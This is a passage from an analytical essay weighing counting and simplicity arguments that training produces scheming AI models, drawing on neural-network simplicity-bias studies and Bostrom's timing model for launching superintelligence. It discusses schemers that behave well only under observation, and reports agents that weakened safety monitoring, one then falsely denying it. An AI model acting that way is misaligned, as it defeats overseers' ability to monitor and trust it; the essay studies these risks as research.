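The same calculation shows why overfitting and scheming are different. Random training problems eliminate nearly all the bad programs because they get many of the problems wrong. A schemer gets them all right on purpose, so training leaves its weight unchanged. Good performance on new problems of the same kind isn't evidence against scheming either, because a schemer would behave differently only when it had a real opportunity to gain power.

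Hubinger then gave a weighted version of the counting argument. Let a be the number of bits in the shortest aligned goal, l the number needed to make a goal long-term, and b the number needed to specify what the goal is about. A complete deceptive goal takes l + b bits, but the last b bits can be almost anything.

Suppose that a is 30, l is 10 and b is 40. The shortest aligned goal is then 20 bits shorter than any deceptive goal. But there are 2^40 deceptive goals, each with a weight of 2^-50, for a total of 2^-10. The aligned goal has a weight of 2^-30, so deception is about a million (2^20) times as likely. The odds favour deception whenever l is smaller than a. Hubinger thinks it is, and that even a complete deceptive goal is probably shorter than an aligned one.

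This argument is valid, but it assumes that most of the 2^40 ways of filling in the last bits produce a workable goal that leads to scheming. If only one in a million did, the odds would be even. The result also depends on the machine. Adding "what the developers want" to the machine as a built-in function makes every existing program one bit longer. If an aligned goal then takes 6 bits and a long-term goal takes at least 11, the odds favour the aligned goal by 32 to 1.

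Hubinger recognises that someone has to choose the machine, and suggests picking one whose prior matches how machine learning generalises in practice. That excludes some machines, but neither of the two in the example. Both give addition a short program, so both predict that networks will learn it. If a schemer and an aligned model behave identically in every test, their behaviour is no evidence of which machine is closer to real training. We therefore can't infer from how well networks generalise whether l is smaller than a.

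Belrose's more basic objection was that the analysis of infinitely long padded programs has "zero relevance to deep learning". Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size, and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. In a related discussion, Belrose accepted that networks are biased towards functions that are simple in some sense, but said she would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. She also argued that her own count is well defined because it covers a finite list of functions.

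She is right about that, although a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), a companion critique, said that Hubinger and others hadn't meant to count functions. The overfitting reply refutes counting arguments that weight all functions equally, but it doesn't refute weighted counting. Belrose's objection to program length is harder for Hubinger to answer. He said he used the formalism mainly to avoid mistakes in reasoning, comparing it to a proof-checker, and agreed that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught". A valid derivation from a universal prior doesn't show that gradient descent follows that prior.

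Belrose and Pope also dispute an assumption shared by Hubinger's simplicity argument and his counting argument, that a model has a separate part for its goal. They expect training to produce a collection of habits suited to particular situations, because a general planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information it rarely used. They add that even a model with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice suit. If the system generated more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the administrators.

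Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. He buys a flight to New York, for example, because he wants to go there, and a model that plans as people do would have goals in the same sense. Belrose says that she and Pope never meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The calculation still depends on whether the goal is a separate part of the model. If a model's goals are spread through its habits, aligned and deceptive models may differ throughout, and comparing the lengths of two short goal statements would then miss most of the difference.

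Belrose and Pope estimate the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent. Their objections weaken the counting argument, but even rejecting that argument wouldn't by itself justify so low an estimate. Carlsmith points out that they don't address arguments about the path training takes. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal early and only later learn that behaving well in training will protect that goal.

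Later work gives counting a smaller role. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predict a model's motivations from how strongly training selects for them through the behaviour they cause, and from how likely they were to arise in the first place. Mallen and Shlegeris still hold that, in some sense, there are vastly more schemers than models that seek reward or selection for its own sake. If both kinds behave identically in training, selection can't separate them, so the prediction depends on how likely each kind was to arise. A commenter on the post objected that counting is invalid unless it rests on the prior of real neural networks, meaning the probability of each kind of algorithm given how engineers design, initialise and train the networks.

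## What measurements of neural networks add

A network's architecture (how its parts connect), the distribution of its random starting parameters and the rule for adjusting them make some functions easy to reach and others almost impossible. Training therefore acts as a reference machine that researchers can examine. They can give a network random parameters and record which function it computes, much as the universal prior uses random bits as programs.

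### Random networks and simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes it completely, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and could in principle compute all of them. They drew 100 million random settings of its parameters and recorded the function each one produced.

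In place of K, they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to earlier passages. With a standard spread of starting parameters, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K, so it roughly halved with each extra bit of measured complexity.

How fast the probability falls with complexity matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit. If the probability falls as 2^-K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If it fell only as 2^-0.8K, a given function with a complexity of 100 bits would still be about a trillion times less likely than one with 50. But there are about a quadrillion times as many 100-bit functions, so as a group they would be about 1,000 times more likely.

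Mingard and colleagues could change the rate by widening the spread of the starting parameters. At the widest setting, they estimated that the simplest functions were still 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most random starts produced one. They then trained a network strongly biased toward simple functions and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested both on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 answers, and picking one of those at random does no better than guessing on the remaining inputs. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets.

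Since the architecture and training data were the same, the experiment is good evidence that the bias towards simplicity helps networks generalise. Larger networks trained on pictures of digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern, although the experimenters had to use a different measure of complexity for them. Despite Belrose's doubts about Kolmogorov complexity, a rough proxy for it predicts what random networks compute, at least for small functions. But the proxy detects only repetition, so it would rate even the digits of pi as almost random.

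### Simple functions that networks rarely produce

The exponential rule sets only an upper limit on probability, so complex outputs are always improbable, but simple ones aren't always probable. *Low Complexity, Low Probability Patterns and Consequences for Algorithmic Probability Applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) shows that many simple outputs are improbable too. This can't happen on a universal machine, where every string has a probability of at least 2^-K, but a less powerful system may have no short input that produces a given simple string.

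In one example, they turned each series of World Bank economic data into 16 bits, writing 1 where the series was above its own average and 0 where it was below. The strings 0000000011111111 and 1111111011111111 have the same measured complexity, but the first was about 1,000 times as common. Any steady growth produces the first string, while the second requires a single sharp dip in the middle of a high stretch.

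Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested how often the simpler of two outputs is the more probable one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Process | Correct, when the process generates the pair | Correct, when every output is equally likely to be picked |
|---|---|---|
| A very limited model of computation | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| Folded shapes of RNA molecules | 78% | 71% |
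| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

They think most of the figures in the last column are slightly too high, because they had not seen every possible output. Simplicity is useful evidence in all four cases, but a success rate of 63 per cent means odds of less than 2 to 1.

The last column is the better guide to predictions about AI goals. Someone who suggests that a network might end up maximising hydrogen has chosen that goal because its description is short, without having seen any network produce it. A short description allows a high probability but doesn't guarantee one. Alaskandarani and Dingle note that neural networks also compute some simple functions only rarely.

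Parity is a well-studied function that is easy to describe but very hard to learn by gradient descent. In one version, the input is 30 bits, 15 of which are secretly chosen, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. There are about 155 million ways to choose the 15 positions, so a program needs only about 27 bits to specify them, plus a few instructions. The function is hard to learn because knowing only some of the right positions gives almost no help in predicting the answer.

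In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained two kinds of network on parities of different lengths. Transformers handled wrong labels better but did poorly on long parities even with plenty of data. Multilayer perceptrons, an older and simpler design, showed the opposite pattern. A transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times as many examples for twice as many steps, did worse than the smaller version. The transformers and perceptrons also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole contrast. But the results suggest that a ranking of functions by how easily one kind of network learns them may not hold for another.

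### What a match with one compressor shows

Ebtekar and colleagues want researchers to investigate whether successful architectures have something close to a universal inductive bias before training. Sterkenburg doubts that the results of Mingard and colleagues are evidence of such a bias. Finding that a network's prior resembles the one implied by a popular compression algorithm identifies one particular bias, but it does not show that the network approximates "the" universal prior, because there is no single universal prior.

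This objection doesn't make the experiment circular, because Mingard and colleagues' prediction could have failed. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published their complexity measure in 1976, long before anyone used it to study these networks, and Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. But the objection does mean that we can't draw conclusions about goals from these experiments alone. We might be able to use a result about seven-bit functions to predict an agent's aims if networks were approximating a single ideal of simplicity, but if they merely share a bias with some compressors, someone has to check separately whether that bias extends to goals.

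### Weight norm and program length

A theorem from 2026 seems to provide the missing link with K. Engineers usually train networks with weight decay, which keeps pushing the parameters, or weights, towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for certain networks the smallest weights that can compute a function f satisfy

‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f).

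Here θ is the list of weights, δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take, and ‖θ‖^p is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a fixed power p of at least 1. If every non-zero weight has size δ, the left side equals the number of non-zero weights. The sign ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

The proof translates between programs and networks in both directions. A program can list a network's non-zero weights and simulate it, and a network can store a program in the pattern of its non-zero weights and run it. The logarithm appears because a weight carries information mainly through its position. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, each carrying about 20 bits.

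The networks must apply the same layers repeatedly, with memory that can grow without limit, so that they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Their weights must also have fixed precision. The theorem describes the best possible network and doesn't show that training finds it.

The theorem is also too coarse for comparing two goals. At a complexity of a million bits, ten extra bits correspond to about half a weight. But the encoding in Musat's proof would use about 375,000 non-zero weights at that size, more than seven times the number the formula gives, because the ratio between the two approaches 1 very slowly as complexity grows. A better encoding may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

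The theorem also gives no way to identify a reference machine. Its formula holds for every universal machine, because the constant in the invariance theorem does not affect the limit. Two forecasters who disagree about which of two goals is simpler could therefore both cite the formula.

Musat also asked whether random weights would reproduce the universal prior in these networks and got a partial negative answer. If each weight is drawn independently and the network keeps growing, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything. The pattern that Mingard and colleagues found in small networks therefore doesn't necessarily hold in universal ones.

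### When more data changes the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more practical account. They treat a network as if it were compressing its training data in two parts, first describing a model and then correcting the model's predictions. The total length is

model length + number of examples × average log loss per example.

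Suppose a network must tell water birds from land birds. A rule based on the background takes 200 bits to describe, and a rule based on the bird's body takes 3,200. The background rule needs an extra 0.3 bits per picture because some water birds are standing on land. After 10,000 pictures, those extra bits add up to the 3,000-bit difference between the rules, so a compressor would use the background before that point and the body afterwards.

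More data doesn't always help, since a still longer rule may predict the training data better by using details that won't appear elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that also carried a misleading colour and a watermark. The watermark predicted the answer well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. They report that as the amount of data grew, the features networks relied on changed in the order that compression predicts.

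A model's length depends on what the learner has built in. Prequential coding estimates this length by adding up the log loss of a learner that has to predict each example before training on it. The learner itself serves as the reference machine, so nobody has to choose a programming language.

If goals behaved like these features, more data still couldn't separate a schemer from an honest model that gives the same answers. But more data could matter when the developers' ratings contain mistakes. A model that aims for high ratings can predict those mistakes, while one that aims for what the developers really want cannot. If this saves 0.01 bits per rating, a million ratings give the first model a 10,000-bit advantage, enough to make up for a goal that takes 1,000 more bits to describe.

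### Whether gradient descent follows volume

Random sampling shows how much of parameter space each function occupies, but gradient descent doesn't pick parameters at random. According to the volume hypothesis, this hardly matters, because most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so training usually ends in one of those. Mingard and colleagues found that random sampling and gradient descent gave similar results in their small networks. Other researchers' experiments had produced conflicting answers.

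Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or -1. The smallest has 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to check. They therefore estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a method from statistical physics, a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The table shows results for their basic network, comparing the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training data with the average test accuracy after gradient descent.

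| Training images | Digits, typical fitting network | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fitting network | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap for digits falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and for clothing from 27 to 9. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that architecture matters more as data accumulate. The trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. With 30 images, the typical fitting network makes about 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent on both tasks. With 600, the ratio falls to 1.4 for clothing but rises to 2.2 for digits. Volume seems to explain much of the networks' success, but gradient descent adds a bias of its own.

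Volume can also give the description length of a single trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting parameters fall in the region around a trained network where its behaviour hardly changes. Minus log2 of that probability is the network's description length in bits, with the architecture and starting distribution as the reference machine. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. Networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions and so had longer descriptions.

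The argument about goals needs this kind of measurement, but the current method is far too imprecise. Detecting a ten-bit difference between two such models would require an accuracy of about one part in 120 million. The simplest version of the method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve on it considerably, but their estimates are still not accurate to within a few bits.

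### From functions to goals

These experiments concern small functions and image features. Nobody has measured and compared the description lengths of a scheming goal and an honest one in a trained network.

Work on emergent misalignment is more directly relevant. Researchers train a language model further on a narrow task that involves bad behaviour, and the model then behaves badly in unrelated situations too. One explanation is that "behave badly" is easier for the model to represent than "behave badly only in this task". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for models that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. A model's internal activity before the extra training also partly predicted its behaviour afterwards, which suggests that earlier training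 had already made some outcomes easier to reach.

The finding fits a simplicity bias but doesn't establish one. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

Evidence about deployed agents is more direct. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. ABC News reported on two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

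No comparison of program lengths could have shown that this happens. But we can't tell from these cases what goals the agents had. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation for it. An agent might disable a monitor because it seeks power or because it is too eager to finish its task. If power-seeking agents did so three times as often as over-eager ones, one such incident would triple the odds that the agent was power-seeking rather than over-eager, a shift of less than two bits. A list of failures also leaves out the times when agents behaved well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

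### A measurement that would test the argument

To test whether goals with shorter descriptions arise more often, researchers could choose pairs of goals that earn the same score in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, such as "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the grader will accept". They would first use prequential coding to measure how many bits a starting network needs to learn each goal separately. Then they would train many copies of the network on tasks where both goals score equally well, place the copies in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, and count how many follow each goal.

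The important result would be how the counts change with the difference in length. If each bit halves a goal's frequency, a three-bit difference should produce odds of 8 to 1, which a few hundred copies could detect. If each bit has only a tenth of that effect, the 50-bit saving that Carlsmith considered for a schemer would make scheming 32 times as likely rather than 10^15 times as likely. It is also possible that the lengths don't predict the counts at all.

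Scheming is harder to test than the grading example, because a schemer that suspects it is being tested will act like an honest model. Researchers would need a way to recognise its goal from the network's internal workings, and could check the method on models they had deliberately trained to scheme. Training thousands of copies of a leading model would also cost too much, so they would have to use small models or further train copies of one existing model in many different runs. They would then have to repeat the experiment to learn whether the result held for other architectures and starting points.

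## When a simplicity comparison can change a decision

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that each extra bit halves a goal's frequency. This finding, like any other, would matter to a choice about AI only if accepting it moved a probability across the point where the best action changes. For example, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent does the same thing at 40 per cent as at 90.

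### Finding the threshold

Suppose a society can either launch a superintelligent AI now or wait. Let p be the probability that launching now ends in catastrophe, G the value of a good outcome, C the value of a catastrophe and W the value of waiting. Launching has an expected value of (1 - p)G + pC, so it is better than waiting when

p < (G - W) / (G - C).

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures value by the remaining life expectancy of an average person alive today, which is about 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A catastrophe would kill everyone at once, so C is zero. In his simplest model, waiting means never launching, and the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or 97.1 per cent.

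A forecaster who puts the risk at 5 per cent expects 1,330 years from launching, and one who puts it at 90 per cent expects 140. Both figures are well above 40, so on these payoffs both should prefer to launch, and their disagreement about the risk doesn't affect the choice.

Bostrom also considers a case where ageing remains uncured and a good outcome brings only 60 years. The threshold is then 20/60, or 33.3 per cent. Launching gives an expected 57 years if the risk is 5 per cent and 6 years if it is 90 per cent, so the two forecasters should now make different choices.

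We can also express this threshold in bits. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to models that put the risk at 5 per cent and models that put it at 90. Her average is 47.5 per cent, so she shouldn't launch. If the low-risk models were one bit simpler, her odds would be 2 to 1 in their favour and her average would be 33.3 per cent, the threshold. Any advantage over one bit, however large, makes launching the better choice. The decision therefore depends on about one bit, although explaining one forecaster's concepts to another may take hundreds.

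### Where Bostrom's advice changes

Bostrom tries seven values for the risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, instead of defending a single estimate. He combines each with seven rates of safety progress, meaning the share of the remaining risk that another year of research removes. He then asks how long to wait before launching.

Waiting a year costs each person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is 5 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year's delay makes the launch safer by only half a percentage point. If the risk is 90 per cent, the same research makes it safer by nine points. Bostrom's formula for the best delay implies that launching at once is best when

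p < (m0 - m1) / (m0 + r).

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress, converted to continuous form.

| Safety progress per year | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best delay at 5% risk | Best delay at 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | 16.9 years |
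| 1% | 69.3% | None | About 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years for a risk of 95 per cent with 1 per cent progress, the same as for a risk of 80 per cent. This looks like a misprint, since his formula gives about 31.)

Risk estimates of 5 and 95 per cent lead to the same advice only if safety research achieves nothing. If research makes slow progress, the recommended delays are very different, and if it makes fast progress, they differ by only a year or two. Forecasters who disagree about the risk therefore also need to estimate how quickly research can reduce it. Comparing the program lengths of catastrophe and safety doesn't provide that estimate.

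The advice also depends on how people value the future. If they discount each year by 3 per cent, centuries of extra life count for much less. With no safety progress, this discount lowers the threshold for launching from 97.1 to about 44 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario such a system is 20 years away. Safety improves by 10 per cent a year until then, at 70 per cent a year for the next few months, and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is 3.6 months for every initial risk tested from 50 to 99 per cent, and zero for risks of 20 per cent or less. Bostrom summarises his practical advice as "swift to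 harbor, slow to berth", although he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

He also lets developers test the system and base their decision on the results. He starts with equal probabilities for the seven risk levels, which average 50 per cent, and assumes that a system's probability of failing a test equals its risk. A system with a 5 per cent risk is therefore 19 times as likely to pass as one with a 95 per cent risk, so a single pass provides more than four bits of evidence for the lower risk over the higher one. That would be enough to settle many disagreements about starting probabilities. However, a schemer that recognised the test would pass it whatever its real risk, so the result would provide almost no evidence.

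### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's parable about an asteroid and the cult that welcomes it is an objection to the comparison with surgery. A patient accepts a dangerous operation because there is good reason to think it can work, whereas the cult has no good reason to expect the asteroid to save them. If the parable fits AI, the probability of catastrophe is close to 1 and the 1,400 years barely affect the calculation.

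*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, also supports this reading. It states that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. If that means a probability above 97.1 per cent, Bostrom's simplest model also implies that nobody should launch. With a risk of 99 per cent and safety progress of only 0.1 per cent a year, the optimal delay in his timing model is 58 years. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. With sufficiently pessimistic inputs, Bostrom's model comes fairly close to their policy.

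Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about which options and outcomes belong in the calculation, as well as about the probabilities. *Martin Randall's Shortform* reports that Yudkowsky considers cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, a better choice than rushing to build the technology. If cryonics has a 50 per cent chance of giving someone 1,400 years, waiting gives them an expected 740 years instead of 40, and the threshold for launching falls from 97.1 to 47.1 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the threshold is still 92.1 per cent. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify longer delays, but he thinks the social obstacles to cryonics are formidable.

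A larger disagreement is over whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. A commenter objected that this choice "trivially overdetermines the answer", and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sound view and is therefore worth working out. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent.

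To measure how much this choice matters, suppose that future generations are worth F years of life for each person now alive, that a catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and that it would otherwise be the same with or without superintelligence. The threshold for launching instead of never launching then becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F), which is 90 per cent when F is about 110 and 5 per cent when F is 25,800. An F of 25,800 corresponds to humanity continuing at its present size for another 25,800 years.

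A dispute between estimates of 5 and 90 per cent can therefore change this choice only if F lies between them. Both forecasters should launch if F is below 5 per cent, and neither should if it is above 90 per cent. Other threats to humanity would raise the threshold, because refusing to launch would then also put future generations at risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

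Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude, could be worse than death. If the bad outcome is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, C is -1,400 and the threshold falls to 48.6 per cent. Bostrom also mentions that p could be the expected share of people who die. In that case, the simplest model favours a launch that kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Most people would refuse for reasons unrelated to the probability of doom.

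Yudkowsky's near-certainty is enough to reject an immediate launch, even with Bostrom's payoffs. For someone who puts the risk at 5 or 50 per cent, the decision depends mostly on the framing.

### Choosing when evidence leaves a range

Evidence may only narrow the risk to a range, which economists call partial identification. Dominitz and Manski explain it with missing data. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer a survey and 45 per cent of those who answer say yes. The true figure for the population is then between 27 per cent, if none of the people who didn't answer would have said yes, and 67 per cent, if all of them would have. A larger survey with the same response rate leaves the range just as wide.

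The same arithmetic can apply to AI. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that AI development leads to one of the situations researchers can study, and a third of that probability ends in catastrophe. Those situations contribute five percentage points of risk. Nobody has evidence about the other 85 per cent, so the total risk could be anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent. More studies of the same situations wouldn't narrow that range.

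A forecaster could get a single number by assuming that the unstudied situations resemble the studied ones, or by assigning the unstudied ones probabilities from a universal prior. Dominitz and Manski warn that stronger assumptions make conclusions more definite but less credible. They call a strong belief without a credible foundation "incredible certitude". They propose instead starting with the whole range, adding weak assumptions that people can defend, and checking whether the decision still depends on what remains unknown.

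The table below gives expected years of life for three actions. It uses Bostrom's figures and assumes that safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Waiting ten years would then reduce the risk to about 35 per cent of its initial level, but about 22 per cent of people would die before the launch.

| Action | Years if the risk is 5% | Years if the risk is 90% | Largest regret |
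|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,330 | 140 | 617 |
| Wait ten years, then launch | 1,080 | 757 | 250 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 1,290 |

The first step is to remove dominated actions. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Never launching gives fewer years than either alternative across the whole range, so it can be removed without a more precise probability. If safety research made no progress, waiting ten years would give about 1,045 years at the low risk and 118 at the high one, and launching now would dominate waiting as well.

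With 10 per cent progress, neither of the two remaining actions dominates the other. Launching now is better if the risk is below 29.5 per cent, and waiting is better if it is higher. A modest assumption may settle the choice. For example, if the risk in the unstudied situations is at least 30 per cent, the total risk is at least 30.5 per cent, so waiting is better across the whole range.

Without such an assumption, one could use maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Launching now could yield as little as 140 years and waiting as little as 757, so waiting is the maximin choice. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage criticised this rule as too pessimistic. Under maximin, the choice depends only on the worst possible outcomes, much as AIXI's choices under the dogmatic prior depend on the threat of hell.

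Savage suggested minimax regret instead, the rule of choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret in a given state is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have in that state. Launching now has a regret of 617 years if the risk is 90 per cent, and waiting has a regret of 250 years if the risk is 5 per cent, so this rule also favours waiting.

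Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose the only options are to launch now or never, and the range runs from 5 to 99 per cent. At the top of the range, launching gives 14 years and never launching gives 40, so the maximin choice is never to launch. But the largest regret from launching is 26 years, while the largest regret from never launching is 1,290, so the minimax regret choice is to launch.

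Both rules depend on the range, which people can also dispute. If it is too narrow, the rules may reject the best action, and if it is too wide, it leaves credible information unused. A universal prior can't set the limits, because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight and so doesn't rule out any level of risk. This doesn't matter in the example with three actions, because both rules recommend waiting even if the risk could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, provided the assumption about safety progress is right.

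### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that people who use these rules are still relying on a probability without stating it. In this example, someone who waits ten years acts as if they put the risk above 29.5 per cent. Since everyone has to act, the Bayesian would rather choose a probability openly and use it consistently.

When two actions have values that change linearly with p, each action's largest regret is proportional to the distance from the threshold, where the actions are equally good, to the end of the range where that action is worse. For a range of 5 to 90 per cent, minimax regret therefore always selects the action that would be better if the risk were 47.5 per cent, the midpoint. Maximin selects the action that would be better at 90 per cent, provided neither action improves as the risk rises.

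Dominitz and Manski would answer that the evidence supports neither figure. The midpoint comes from the limits of the range and a wish to avoid large mistakes, and calling it a belief makes it sound better informed than it is. They similarly criticize Bayesian treatments of missing data for requiring a prior even when there is little credible basis for choosing one.

The Bayesian is right that everyone has to act on one side of the threshold. But choosing to wait commits a person only to the claim that the risk is high enough to justify waiting, not to odds of 1,024 to 1 or to any opinion about program length. Needing some prior is also no reason to prefer a simplicity prior, since any other coherent prior would allow a decision too.

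### When expected value is undefined

The Bayesian approach also needs the expected values to exist, and with a universal prior they may not. Peter de Blanc proved in 2009 that, under certain assumptions, no policy has a well-defined expected utility for an agent whose utilities are unbounded and whose hypotheses include every computable environment.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that for every positive whole number n there is a possible future that takes n bits to describe and contains 4^n happy lives. Its weight is 2^-n, so it contributes 2^n lives to the expected total. The contributions are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If every second future instead contains suffering of the same size, the running total goes 2, -2, 6, -10 and so on, with ever larger swings. Real programs can make the problem much worse, because a short program can specify a number far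 larger than 4^n.

If launching and waiting both leave such futures possible, neither has an expected value, so the threshold formula can't be applied. Choosing another universal machine doesn't help, because it changes each future's weight by at most a constant factor, while the values keep growing. A finite amount of evidence may not help either, because it can leave infinitely many of these futures possible.

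Bostrom avoids this problem by leaving out more exotic possibilities. He says in a footnote that including them may make people's expected remaining lifespan infinite both with and without AI. Discounting can also limit the total. At a continuous rate of 3 per cent a year, even an endless life of constant quality is worth about 33 years of present life.

A limit on value makes the sum finite, but if the limit is very high, the decision can still depend on remote possibilities. Suppose the largest possible future contains 10^30 lives and takes 60 bits to describe. With a weight of 2^-60, its expected value is roughly 900 billion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. On another reasonable machine, the description might take 120 bits, and the expected value would be less than a millionth of a life. The choice of machine hardly affects a long series of ordinary predictions,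 but here it could decide whether this future outweighs everyone now living.

### Four tests for a simplicity argument

A simplicity argument deserves weight in a decision if it passes four tests:

1. **An independent machine.** Someone chose the reference machine for reasons unrelated to the answer it gives.
2. **A large enough gap.** The difference in length exceeds the translation cost between that machine and any other that people consider acceptable.
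3. **Fully specified rivals.** Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to possible observations, so that people can compare their lengths and update on evidence, including precursors agreed in advance.
4. **A crossed threshold.** Accepting the result changes which action is best.

Hubinger's argument that training favours deceptive models is a good argument for catastrophe to test, because training could serve as an independent machine. But Hubinger didn't specify a machine, and Carlsmith's estimated saving of perhaps 50 bits is small enough that a change of programming language could erase it.

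The rival hypotheses are also incomplete. Without a prediction of when a schemer would stop behaving well, or of what researchers would find inside it, new evidence could not count for or against the argument.

Whether a simplicity argument changes a decision depends on the probability the forecaster starts with. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent if training produces a schemer and 5 per cent if it doesn't, and the choice is between launching now and waiting ten years. A forecaster who thinks scheming has a 10 per cent chance puts the total risk at 13.5 per cent and prefers to launch. A ten-bit simplicity advantage for scheming would raise that risk to about 89 per cent, so she should wait. A forecaster who began with even odds would already prefer to wait, so the argument wouldn't change his choice.

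She might not need to accept the argument in full. If she gave it about a 21 per cent chance of being right and otherwise kept her original estimate, her overall estimate would reach the 29.5 per cent threshold. An argument that fails some of the tests can therefore still affect a cautious person's decision. But the 21 per cent would be her own judgement of how far to trust the argument, and it can't be calculated from program length.

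A common argument against catastrophe is that AI has developed for decades without one, so a sudden break from that record would take longer to describe than its continuation. An ordinary programming language would be a fair way to measure the two descriptions. However, the extra length depends on whether the forecaster treats history as data to be predicted or as background knowledge, and people could easily choose whichever supports the answer they want.

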